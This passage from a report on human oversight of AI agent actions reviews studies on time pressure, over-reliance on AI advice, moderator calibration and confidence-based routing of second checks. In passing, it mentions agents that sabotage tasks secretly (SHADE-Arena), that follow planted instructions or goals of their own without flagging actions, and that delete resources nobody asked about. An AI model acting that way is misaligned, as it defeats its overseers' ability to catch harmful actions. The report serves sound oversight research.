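|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Unaided accuracy was about five points lower at 2 seconds than at 10, but confidence was similar at all three viewing times, which looks like a small loss of calibration. People were right only 74% of the time when they chose "definitely" for their first answer, and they chose it more often after seeing the system's answer.

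Wrong answers from the system lowered people's accuracy at every viewing time. Accuracy fell 44% from its level before the advice at 2 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. The difference wasn't significant, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition, so the experiment can't rule out that time pressure makes people worse at catching AI errors.

Experts also rely more on AI when they are hurried. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's estimate. Half the images had a 10-second countdown and blurred before it ended. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

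*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which experts made judgements with AI help, both with and without a countdown. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 cases in each condition. The resulting errors averaged 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Average confidence differed by only 0.02 points on a five-point scale between the two conditions. This stability may have been appropriate, because the experts' average error with AI help barely grew under the countdown.

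The task closest to an approval prompt is in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024). Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice less accurately when they had less time. Showing more of the system's reasoning helped, but didn't offset the harm from time pressure. The reported ratings cover workload, trust and usability, not confidence in each decision.

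*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 luggage-screening experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds per X-ray and followed many wrong recommendations. In Salatino and colleagues' own experiment, 36 military cadets and officers decided whether to launch simulated drone attacks. They felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had 4 seconds than when they had 15 (70.8 against 73.3, on a scale from −100 to 100). Salatino and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance, but they don't report participants' confidence or how often they followed the AI.

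Time pressure can improve results when the system is better than the person. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under pressure they followed it and did as well or better. This finding offers little reassurance about approval work, where the reviewer is there to catch the agent's mistakes.

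### Deadlines, quotas and interruptions

Most of these experiments put a deadline on each item. A quota instead lets the person spend longer on a hard case by hurrying an easy one. The puzzle test's overall time limit worked this way, as do the targets that some content moderators work under. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of cases waiting, not from a countdown.

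A developer facing a permission prompt usually has neither a deadline nor a quota, and the command waits until they respond. They hurry because every second spent reading the prompt holds up the agent and gives them more time to lose track of their own task. In the model, a penalty for each second lowers the bound much as a deadline does, except that the developer decides how far. A developer who supervises several agents at once also has a queue, which adds something like a quota.

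Developers who want to get back to work also have a reason to approve a flagged action. In Claude Code, a plain no usually stops the agent and leaves the developer to sort out what happens next. Participants in these experiments had no such incentive, because "same" and "different" ended a trial equally fast. This difference could make misses more common than the experiments suggest, but none of them tested it.

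People may also keep hurrying after time pressure ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Those who began without timers worked faster once the timers appeared and stayed fast after the timers were gone.

### Whether slowing reviewers down helps

Making people decide before they see the AI's answer can slow them down. In the alien puzzles, this cut over-reliance under time pressure from 59% to 44%. It also raised the time per puzzle from 41 to 55 seconds, so a person could finish about 22 puzzles in 20 minutes instead of 29. The scores, 76% and 74%, didn't differ reliably. Without timers, deciding first made no significant difference to over-reliance, time or score.

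People who resist bad advice may also resist good advice, so reducing over-reliance on AI may not improve accuracy. Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that people over-relied on the AI less when its input was delayed and shown only selectively, but they also disregarded correct advice more often. If the AI's input is a warning about a dangerous command, reviewers could miss more harm as a result.

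People don't always take longer when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared people who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings with people who saw the findings alongside the X-ray. According to Swaroop and colleagues, the two groups took about the same time.

Giving people more time has had opposite effects in different experiments. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which more time helped people move away from an AI's recommendation and use their own knowledge. But *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) found that people who had already given their own answer followed the AI more when they had longer for their final decision. Perhaps people need time to move away from whichever answer they start with. A reviewer of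 agent actions usually starts with the agent's proposal, so extra time should encourage scrutiny. However, the freelancers who spent 20 minutes checking GPT-4's answers grew more confident in the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

None of these experiments tested the simplest delay to build, which is locking the "approve" button for a few seconds. People might use the wait to read the command, or they might look at another window until it ends. There is also no good evidence on how much delay developers would accept. They can easily avoid the delay by allowing commands in advance, in which case nobody reviews the action.

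Delays might be more acceptable if they applied only where they help. In an exploratory analysis of the alien puzzles under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues split people into two halves by how often they accepted the AI's mistakes. On hard puzzles, deciding before seeing the AI's advice raised the more reliant half's accuracy from 55% to 70%. The less reliant half did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice immediately. How much people over-relied was fairly stable during a session, so software could in principle identify whom to slow down, though it would need seeded tests to do so.

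Based on the accumulation model, the delay could instead come after the click. If the command waited three seconds before running, with a visible way to cancel it, a developer could act on doubts that arise just after the choice. The wait would disrupt their work little because they could carry on with other tasks. But the evidence for such late doubts covers only a fraction of a second after a choice, and no one has tested whether they would stop many harmful commands.

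## What counts as a correct decision: evidence from content moderation

Experiments on time pressure mostly use questions with a known answer, such as whether two photographs show the same face. Many real decisions have no known answer. Trained content moderators, for example, often disagree about whether a borderline post breaks the rules, so the same moderator can look calibrated or overconfident depending on whose opinion counts as correct.

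### From an automated flag to an audit

On Facebook, software removes most content that breaks the rules and sends some of the rest to human reviewers, who also handle reports from users. The software ranks the queue by how severe a post is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. The reviewers apply a written policy. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million removals in the EU in the first half of 2025, excluding adverts and Marketplace listings. Software made 19.3 million of them, but its share varied greatly with the type of content.

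| Reason for removal | Items removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

People therefore make most of the removals for bullying and threats, where tone and context matter a great deal.

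Ranking the queue also changes the base rate of violations that moderators see. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimate that 0.29% of tweets on one day in September 2022 were hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of all tweets that the best classifiers scored highest. If moderators reviewed only that 3.2%, about 4.5% of their queue would be hateful.

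Public figures on moderators' time per item and accuracy targets are hard to find. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Metrics for Content Moderation* explains that companies commonly set a target time and track how many cases exceed it, but it gives no typical values. Facebook took a median of 9.2 hours to act on users' reports of illegal content in the first half of 2025, but that includes the time the reports waited before anyone reviewed them.

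TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes several ways companies can find mistakes. They can have a second person decide a sample of cases again, send cases with known answers back through the queue (a seeded test), or count how often users win appeals. Seeded cases must look exactly like ordinary ones, which is difficult when moderators can see a user's history.

### One moderator, several accuracy figures

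Suppose a moderator reviews 100 borderline posts. For each post, 70% of her trained colleagues would remove it and 30% would leave it up. She removes all 100 and says each time that she is 90% sure she is right.

If one randomly chosen colleague audits each decision, about 70 of the removals will count as right. If nine colleagues vote independently on each post instead, the chance that most of them favour removal is

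Σⱼ₌₅⁹ C(9, j) × 0.7ʲ × 0.3⁹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.90

where C(9, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from nine. About 90 removals will then count as right. Her 90% confidence is calibrated against the vote and 20 percentage points too high against the single auditor. Her Brier score is 0.09 against the vote and 0.25 against the auditor, no better than always saying 50%.

The table adds an expert panel that reads the policy more narrowly and agrees with only 60 removals. It also assumes that 20 authors appeal and 10 win.

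| Standard | Removals that count as right | Her 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One colleague | 70 of 100 | 20 points too high |
| Majority of three colleagues | 78 of 100 | 12 points too high |
| Majority of nine colleagues | 90 of 100 | Calibrated |
| Expert panel | 60 of 100 | 30 points too high |
| Appeals, if unappealed removals count as right | 90 of 100 | Calibrated |
| Appeals, if only appealed removals count | 10 of 20 | 40 points too high |

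She made the same decisions in every row. A larger panel makes the majority easier to predict, but 30% of her colleagues still disagree with each removal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) objects that majority labels present such contested judgements as the truth.

Instead of giving up on measuring calibration, as *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) proposes in its title, a company can ask moderators what share of their colleagues would remove the post. The honest answer here is 70%, and the company can check it against how a panel votes.

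### How often moderators disagree

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) describes two studies in which moderators judged comments from large Reddit forums. Pairs of moderators disagreed about 23% of the comments in one study and 13% in the other. In both studies, moderators' judgements differed from what had actually happened to the comment 26% to 28% of the time. Their accuracy was therefore 77% or 87% when measured against another moderator's opinion, but 72% to 74% when measured against the actual outcome. The actual outcome may be the worse standard, since some comments probably stayed up because no moderator looked at them.

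Written rules help people agree, but people still disagree when applying them. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), annotators judged Arabic posts that Facebook had censored. Their kappa (1 is perfect agreement) was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's rules and 0.37 when they gave their own opinion. The panel that judged drug alerts in Seoul had similar trouble agreeing.

People disagree most near the boundary between categories. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that 42.6% of the disagreement in HateXplain, a widely used collection of labelled posts, was over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive. Tonneau and colleagues found the highest agreement on the most extreme hate speech. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) notes, citing earlier research, that non-professional moderators often change their minds about a post over time without learning anything new.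 Reviewers can't be perfectly calibrated against such judgments because the standard keeps changing.

Moderation logs from real forums also contain conflicting decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. About one in seven actions belonged to a case in which moderators had made conflicting decisions. Nearly half of those actions came from cases that involved an automated tool, so some of the disputes were people correcting software. But a disagreement appears in the log only if a second moderator acts on the same comment, so the log probably misses many.

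Alipour and colleagues treat the last action in each case as the correct one. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been moderating for 51 days longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 65). They interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones. The difference could also reflect rank, because the log doesn't record whether the decision that prevailed was better.

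### What platforms' error figures measure

Meta estimates how many of its removals are correct by having people label a sample of them again. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that two people may review an item, with a third to break ties. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) uses this method to estimate that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of the first half of 2026. These figures combine decisions by software and by people, so they don't measure how accurate the human reviewers are.

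TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) announcement reports a higher figure than Meta's, an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, when TikTok removed 27.8 million items in the EU. The announcement doesn't define accuracy or explain who checked the decisions, so readers can't tell from the two figures which company makes fewer mistakes.

A company's figures can also change because its labellers start labelling differently. Meta estimates banned content's share of what users see by labelling a sample of views. On Instagram, the estimate for adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures, which changed how people labelled the sample. If a company scored moderators' confidence against these labels during such a change, the moderators'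 measured calibration could improve or worsen even if they did nothing differently.

Removals look much less accurate in appeals than in Meta's audits. Over two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them under the DSA, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take disputes to independent bodies. From April 2025 to March 2026, one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned 187 of the 341 Facebook removals (55%) for which it could examine the content, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

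Meta estimated from its own audits that roughly 10% of removals on Facebook during that period were wrong. The two figures can both be right, because people mostly appeal when they think a decision was wrong. At a 10% error rate, the ratio of wrong removals to right ones is 1 to 9. Among the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe examined, it was 187 to 154, which is about 11 times higher. Selection alone would explain the gap if wrong removals were 11 times as likely as right ones to reach the centre. That is plausible, but the centre may also interpret Facebook's rules differently from Meta's auditors, and Meta's figure is worldwide.

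An error rate based on appeals depends on how default rulings are counted. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user by default in 72% of its decisions because the platform hadn't supplied the content. It overturned 59% of the platform decisions it could examine, but the rate would be 88% if the defaults were counted as mistakes.

### Why appeals rarely reveal wrongful approvals

An appeal requires someone who knows about the decision and objects to it. The author of a removed post has a reason to complain. But when a moderator wrongly leaves a post up, the author has no objection, and most people who see the post don't know that a moderator reviewed it.

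Tumblr has reported far more successful appeals from users contesting decisions about their own content or accounts than from people who had reported someone else's content. Automattic, which owns the blogging site, says the first group won 3,488 appeals in the second half of 2025. According to its *Report Appeals*, the second group won no appeals and lost two in the first half of 2025, and the company classed another 159 as invalid.

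A system that lets people challenge decisions to leave content up will uncover more content that was wrongly left up. Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 5,000 eligible disputes about content that platforms had left up, compared with about 2,000 about removed content. It overturned 63% of the leave-up decisions it could examine and 52% of the removals. For posts reported as hate speech, Courthouse News gives overturn rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

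These figures still omit posts that nobody reports, so finding those posts requires a sample that doesn't depend on complaints. Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label 540,000 tweets, then checked five months later which ones were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still up, so Twitter had removed at most about 20% of them, and probably fewer, because users may have deleted some of the missing tweets themselves.

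An audit of removals would not detect the violating posts that a platform failed to remove. A platform could be right about 90% of the posts it removes and still miss 80% of the posts it should have removed. According to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), only Facebook, YouTube and Snap published prevalence figures, which cover missed content.

When a developer refuses a useful command from an AI agent, nobody files an appeal, as someone whose post was removed might. A company that wants to know how many refusals were mistaken therefore has to sample them, just as it has to sample approvals.

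### Few studies record moderators' confidence

Research on moderators seldom measures how sure they are. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) mainly measured speed, and found that structured explanations cut professional moderators' decision time by 7.4%. They note that published research with real moderators is scarce. *HateBuffer* (2025) measured accuracy, time, and the share of hate speech that participants deleted. Koshy and colleagues found that a system for sending contested posts to a panel helped moderators resolve difficult cases more confidently, but this finding comes from moderators thinking aloud, so it can't show whether their confidence was justified.

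In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers to label three news articles each as politically left, centre or right. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, saw a label and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then answered again. The label that counted as correct was a rating of the whole news outlet, which may not suit every article.

| | Before AI | After AI |
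|---|---|---|
| Answers that matched the outlet's rating | 47% | 47% |
| Answers that matched the AI's label | 61% | 72% |
| Agreement among participants (1 is perfect) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Average confidence | 5.29 | 5.75 |

Participants became more confident but no more accurate when judged against the outlet's rating. They did improve when judged by how well they agreed with each other, but they had all seen the AI's suggestions, so the extra agreement is weak evidence that their confidence was justified.

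Confidence rose by 0.46 points when the AI's label matched the outlet's rating and by 0.45 when it didn't. No group reconsidered its answers without AI help, so part of the rise could have come from reconsidering alone. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that without a defensible standard, nobody can tell whether participants relied on the AI too much.

### Agent actions with and without a clear answer

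Nearly everyone would agree on the correct decision for some agent actions. If an agent tries to delete a production database that nobody asked it to touch, the user, the company's security team and an outside auditor would all want the reviewer to reject the action. A reviewer's calibration on such actions should be about the same whichever of them decides what counts as correct.

Whether other actions are correct depends on what the user wanted. In Yan's experiment with an imaginary assistant, 30 of 34 people let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, though the assigned task didn't require the call. By Yan's standard, the 4 who refused were right, so the group's accuracy was 12%, but it was 88% if the majority's choice is the standard. If everyone had been 90% sure, the group would have been almost perfectly calibrated by the majority's standard and 78 points overconfident by Yan's.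 For actions like this, a reviewer's confidence can at best predict whether the decision agrees with a chosen standard.

The user's own opinion is an obvious standard for a correct decision, because only the user knows what the instruction meant. But the user is often also the reviewer, and comparing reviewers' decisions with their own later opinions partly measures their consistency. Users may also judge an action more harshly after it has gone wrong. An outside auditor avoids these problems but has to guess what the user wanted. Content moderation mostly lacks this difficulty, because the auditor can read the same post and policy as the reviewer.

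Some of the disagreement would be easier to handle if reviewers gave two separate probabilities, one that the action will cause damage that is hard to undo and one that the user would object to it. An engineer can often check afterwards whether the damage occurred. The company has to decide whose answer counts on the user's objection before it collects any confidence ratings, or it could later pick the standard that makes its reviewers look best.

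## Using a reviewer's confidence to decide what gets a second check

Few companies could pay two people to check every flagged action, but many could ask a second person to check the ones the first reviewer was unsure about. Those actions could also get a slower check, such as a trial run on a copy of the files, or be handled by a safe default, which usually means they stay blocked. All three options save effort only if reviewers tend to be unsure about the actions they are more likely to misjudge.

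### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose a reviewer is about to approve an action. The earlier rule for when a check is worth making needs an extra term here, because a second check can also stop useful work by mistake. It is worthwhile when

chance of harm × catch rate × cost of a miss > cost of the check + chance of no harm × false rejection rate × cost of a needless refusal

Both rates here belong to the second check.

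Say that a miss costs 600 minutes of repairs, a needless refusal costs 60 minutes, and the second check takes 5 minutes. It catches 80% of the harmful actions that the first reviewer would have approved and wrongly rejects 5% of the acceptable ones. If p is the chance of harm, the average cost of each option in minutes is

approve: 600p

second check: 5 + 0.2 × 600p + 0.05 × 60(1 − p) = 8 + 117p

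reject: 60(1 − p)

Approving has the lowest expected loss when the chance of harm is below about 1.7%, and rejecting has the lowest when it is above about 29%. Actions between these thresholds should get a second check.

Two imaginary reviewers, Ella and Finn, are both perfectly calibrated and approve the same 1,000 actions, 10 of which are harmful. Ella puts the chance of harm at 6% for 100 actions, 6 of which are harmful, and at 0.44% for the other 900, 4 of which are harmful. Finn puts it at 1% for every action.

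| What gets a second check | Harmful actions that get through, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 100 hours |
| The 100 actions Ella doubts | 5.2 | 65 hours |
| 100 of Finn's actions, picked at random | 9.2 | 105 hours |
| Everything | 2 | 153 hours |

Using Ella's doubts to decide what gets a second check saves 35 hours. Finn's confidence never varies, so it can only be used to check all of his approvals or none of them. His answers are always below the 1.7% cutoff, so the best policy is to check none. If a miss were twice as bad, the cutoff would fall to about 0.8% and all his approvals would need a second check.

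Calibration determines whether a company can put a reviewer's stated numbers directly into the formula. If Ella said 0.6% and 0.04% instead of 6% and 0.44%, the rule would send nothing for a second check, even though she still doubted the right 100 actions. A company that noticed this in seeded tests could lower her cutoff. No cutoff would make Finn's answers useful, though, because routing can save only as much as a reviewer's confidence discrimination allows.

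People using Microsoft's redesigned display of a web agent's work were about as confident in their wrong acceptances as in their right ones. A second reviewer who checked only the least confident acceptances would therefore have found few of the mistakes.

### A second check that repeats the first

The 80% catch rate in the example may be too high, because actions that one reviewer misjudges are often hard for the next. This was true of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed. If the second check caught only 30% of Ella's mistakes, it would save 5 hours instead of 35.

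Showing the second reviewer the first reviewer's answer may make this worse. In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), second reviewers saw the complete first review and could accept, edit or reject it. They accepted 673 of 800 reviews unchanged, including all 343 in three of the queues, though this may be because the first reviews were good. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model passes its doubtful cases to a stronger one without revealing its verdict. Seeing the verdict would give the second model more information, but would also make its errors depend on the first model's.

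### Google DeepMind's fact-checking raters

One of the clearest gains from routing comes from a study that used an AI's confidence rather than a person's. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge whether 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with web search judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict. If that share exceeded 62%, the AI's verdict stood. People decided the other 280 by majority vote.

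| Who judged | Right on the 280 low-confidence sentences | Right on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's search results and quotes | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on sentences where the AI's confidence was low, so giving them those sentences corrected a net total of about 30 mistakes. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may slightly overstate it, though a range of other cutoffs also helped. Practice may explain part of the further rise to 91.3%, because many of those raters could have taken part before. In a later round, unaided raters were more accurate than before, and showing raters the AI's evidence no longer helped.

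Jain and colleagues also compared several ways of helping people with the 280 sentences. When people saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict, they were right on 86% of the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. In the debate version, people saw two such arguments, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This removed the over-reliance, but people stopped benefiting when the AI was right, which Jain and colleagues count as under-reliance. Overall, people who saw the debate did no better than people without help.

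The raters may have ignored the debate, which was twice as long as the next-longest kind of help. The model also had no training in arguing both sides. Showing raters only the search results and quotes worked better, raising their accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. The equivalent for an approval prompt might be a list of the branches a command would delete, without the agent's argument for deleting them.

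### When people overrate what they know

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) studies how best to divide work between people and an AI fact-checker. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. They saw a calibrated probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o that each statement was true, and could search the web.

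People were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as if they had followed the AI on every statement (73.3%). But when the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, clearly better than a coin flip. When the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it.

People therefore gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this happened much more because people overrated their own information than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the distrust would have added 0.1. These estimates assume that everyone combined information by the same rule. Professionals may also behave differently, since an earlier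 study of radiologists found the opposite pattern.

People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance. This had only a small effect on the quality of their own information.

In the second stage, about 2,000 people tried five policies.

| Who decides | What people see | Right |
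|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Only the average probability for such statements | 74.7% |
| AI always (calculated) | – | 73.3% |
| People always | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| People always | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People always | Only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |

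The best division of work let the AI decide statements when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the remaining statements along with the AI's probability. Showing people that probability added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the gain came from how the statements were divided between the AI and people.

Asking people for their own probabilities would have added little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the person's probability and the AI's would be right 75.3% of the time, barely above the best policy. This is discouraging for using a reviewer's confidence to decide what gets a second check, though the participants were amateurs checking statements from Wikipedia, not developers judging work they had asked for. The cutoffs also treat both kinds of error as equally bad, but it would be reckless for an AI to approve every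 action it rated 69% likely to be safe.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the statements behind it. This was slightly wrong. People without the AI's help did 1.6 points better than predicted, apparently because the statements the AI was confident about were also easier for people. The ranking in the table doesn't depend on this assumption, because the second stage tested the policies on people.

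For a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search, Agarwal and colleagues project that the best policy would still send 13.9% of statements to people but would be right 86.7% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone. They recruited no new participants, so they had to assume that people who see "50%" do equally well whichever model produced it. Statements that a stronger model rates at 50% may also be harder for people, and then the small gain could disappear.

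### When a person and a machine beat the better of the two

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

Three quantities determine whether a combination can help: how accurate each partner is, how strongly their errors are correlated, and how well confidence shows which one to trust. Suppose the team keeps any answer on which both partners agree and picks one side when they disagree. If the machine is the more accurate partner, the team beats it only when

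chance of picking the right side > share of cases where only the machine is right / share of cases where they disagree

The correlation of errors, ρ, affects both shares through the chance that both partners are wrong:

both wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ × √[e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates. The table applies this to a person who is right 80% of the time and a machine that is right 90% of the time.

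| Correlation of errors | Only the person is right | Best possible team accuracy | How often the team must pick the right side to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 98% | More than 69% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 92% | More than 86% |
| 0.67 | 0% | 90% | No gain possible |

Confidence discrimination lets the team choose correctly between the person's judgment and the machine's. If neither partner's confidence carries any information, the team can do no better than always follow the machine. Routing helps when confidence identifies a group of cases on which the person is more likely than the machine to be right, as it did with DeepMind's 280 sentences.

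Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested whether confidence matters by removing it when combining human and machine judgments. Without it, adding a person to language models no longer reliably improved predictions of neuroscience results. In a picture-recognition task, removing confidence made no difference and a weighted vote was enough, because the machines' confidence scores were bunched near the top and carried little information.

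In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) express the condition in terms of overrides. A team that always keeps the answers its partners share will beat both of them exactly when, in disagreements, it is right more often than wrong both when it sides with the person and when it sides with the machine. This is nearly an arithmetic identity, so it explains results better than it predicts them. Three of the seven clinical studies they examined showed a gain. In one that didn't, radiologists reading knee scans were right in 202 of the 440 cases where they kept their own answer over the AI's. Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%.

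Correlation also matters when choosing who does the second check. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, derive a formula for the accuracy of an ideal combination. For two equally accurate partners and two possible answers, it reduces to

combined accuracy = Φ(z(a) × √[2 / (1 + ρ)])

where a is each partner's accuracy and ρ is now the correlation between their underlying evidence, not their errors. In their picture-recognition experiment, this correlation was about 0.7 between two people and 0.4 between a person and a machine. If each partner is right 80% of the time, adding a second person would raise accuracy to about 82%, and adding a machine would raise it to about 84%. The formula assumes bell-shaped evidence and perfect use of both partners' confidence, so real gains would probably be smaller.

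Guo and colleagues go further and claim an exact limit on error correlation, above which using confidence can't help. Their formulas don't support this claim. For two partners who are each right 80% of the time, they give the limit as 0.8, but the formula yields 3.2, and no correlation can exceed 1. Another of their formulas gives about 97.7% accuracy for the same pair when their errors are independent. But both partners would then be wrong on the same case 4% of the time, so choosing between their answers can't be right more than 96% of the time.

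### Routing by the agent's own confidence

An agent could also decide when to ask for review, which would spare people from looking at most actions. This sometimes works well with AI systems that judge answers. In *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026), a model called Jev passed the cases it was least confident about, about a tenth of the total, to a GPT model. On one test, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7%, compared with 90.2% when the same number of cases were chosen at random.

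A weaker first model has to send far more cases for a second check. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a small model, Kev-4B, came within one point of the stronger Opus on one benchmark only by sending Opus 80% of the cases. High confidence can also be a poor guide to accuracy. In an empathy-labelling task in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items but right on only 38% of those.

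Agents' stated confidence may vary too little to be useful. *READY or Not* (2026) tested business agents that could answer "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". Their success rate ranged from 86% for "yes" to 34% for cases they called medically ambiguous, but their average confidence fell only from 89% to 80%. Because some agents used only a few confidence values, a slightly stricter target could send many more cases to people at once. Across three increasingly strict targets, the share of Opus 5's cases that needed review rose from 0.8% to 22.4% and then 37.9%. All of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases needed review at the two stricter targets.

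Even when an AI is right to be unsure, a person may do no better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended the DeepMind approach to questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. On the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and people 28.4%. Across all 952 test questions, routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four questions, and the study was far too small to tell this from chance. The people were not experts, and GPT-5-mini is well behind current models.

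People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of questions, so a perfect router could have reached about 78% accuracy. But on the deception questions, GPT-5-mini's confidence predicted which of its answers were right no better than chance. Some of those questions came from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a monitor can spot an AI agent secretly sabotaging its task. People noticed red flags familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations, so each could have corrected some of the other's mistakes.

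An agent's confidence may also be about what an action will do, rather than whether the user wants it done. An overeager agent can be correctly certain that a command will delete the old branches but wrong about whether the user wanted them gone. An agent that is following planted instructions or pursuing a goal of its own has no reason to flag the action. Routing by the agent's confidence is therefore most likely to fail on some of the actions that most need a reviewer.

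## Whether oversight metrics should score calibration

A company can route actions by a reviewer's confidence only if it has checked how well that confidence predicts correct decisions, which requires asking reviewers how confident they are and scoring their answers. Most oversight metrics in use or under discussion leave out confidence.

### What companies record and what the law asks for

Approvals, rejections and response times are the obvious things to track because software can log them easily. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a shared format that also records whether a reviewer rewrote the agent's work, abstained or passed the decision to someone else. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies record when they discovered each defect in an AI system's work, how severe it was and whether a person had reviewed the work. Companies could then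 count some of the defects that reviewers missed, which they can't do from an approval rate, but only those that somebody later notices.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give a longer list in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. They would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per item, how often reviewers escalate or override, and the share of planted errors they catch. If reviewers have more work than they can handle, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

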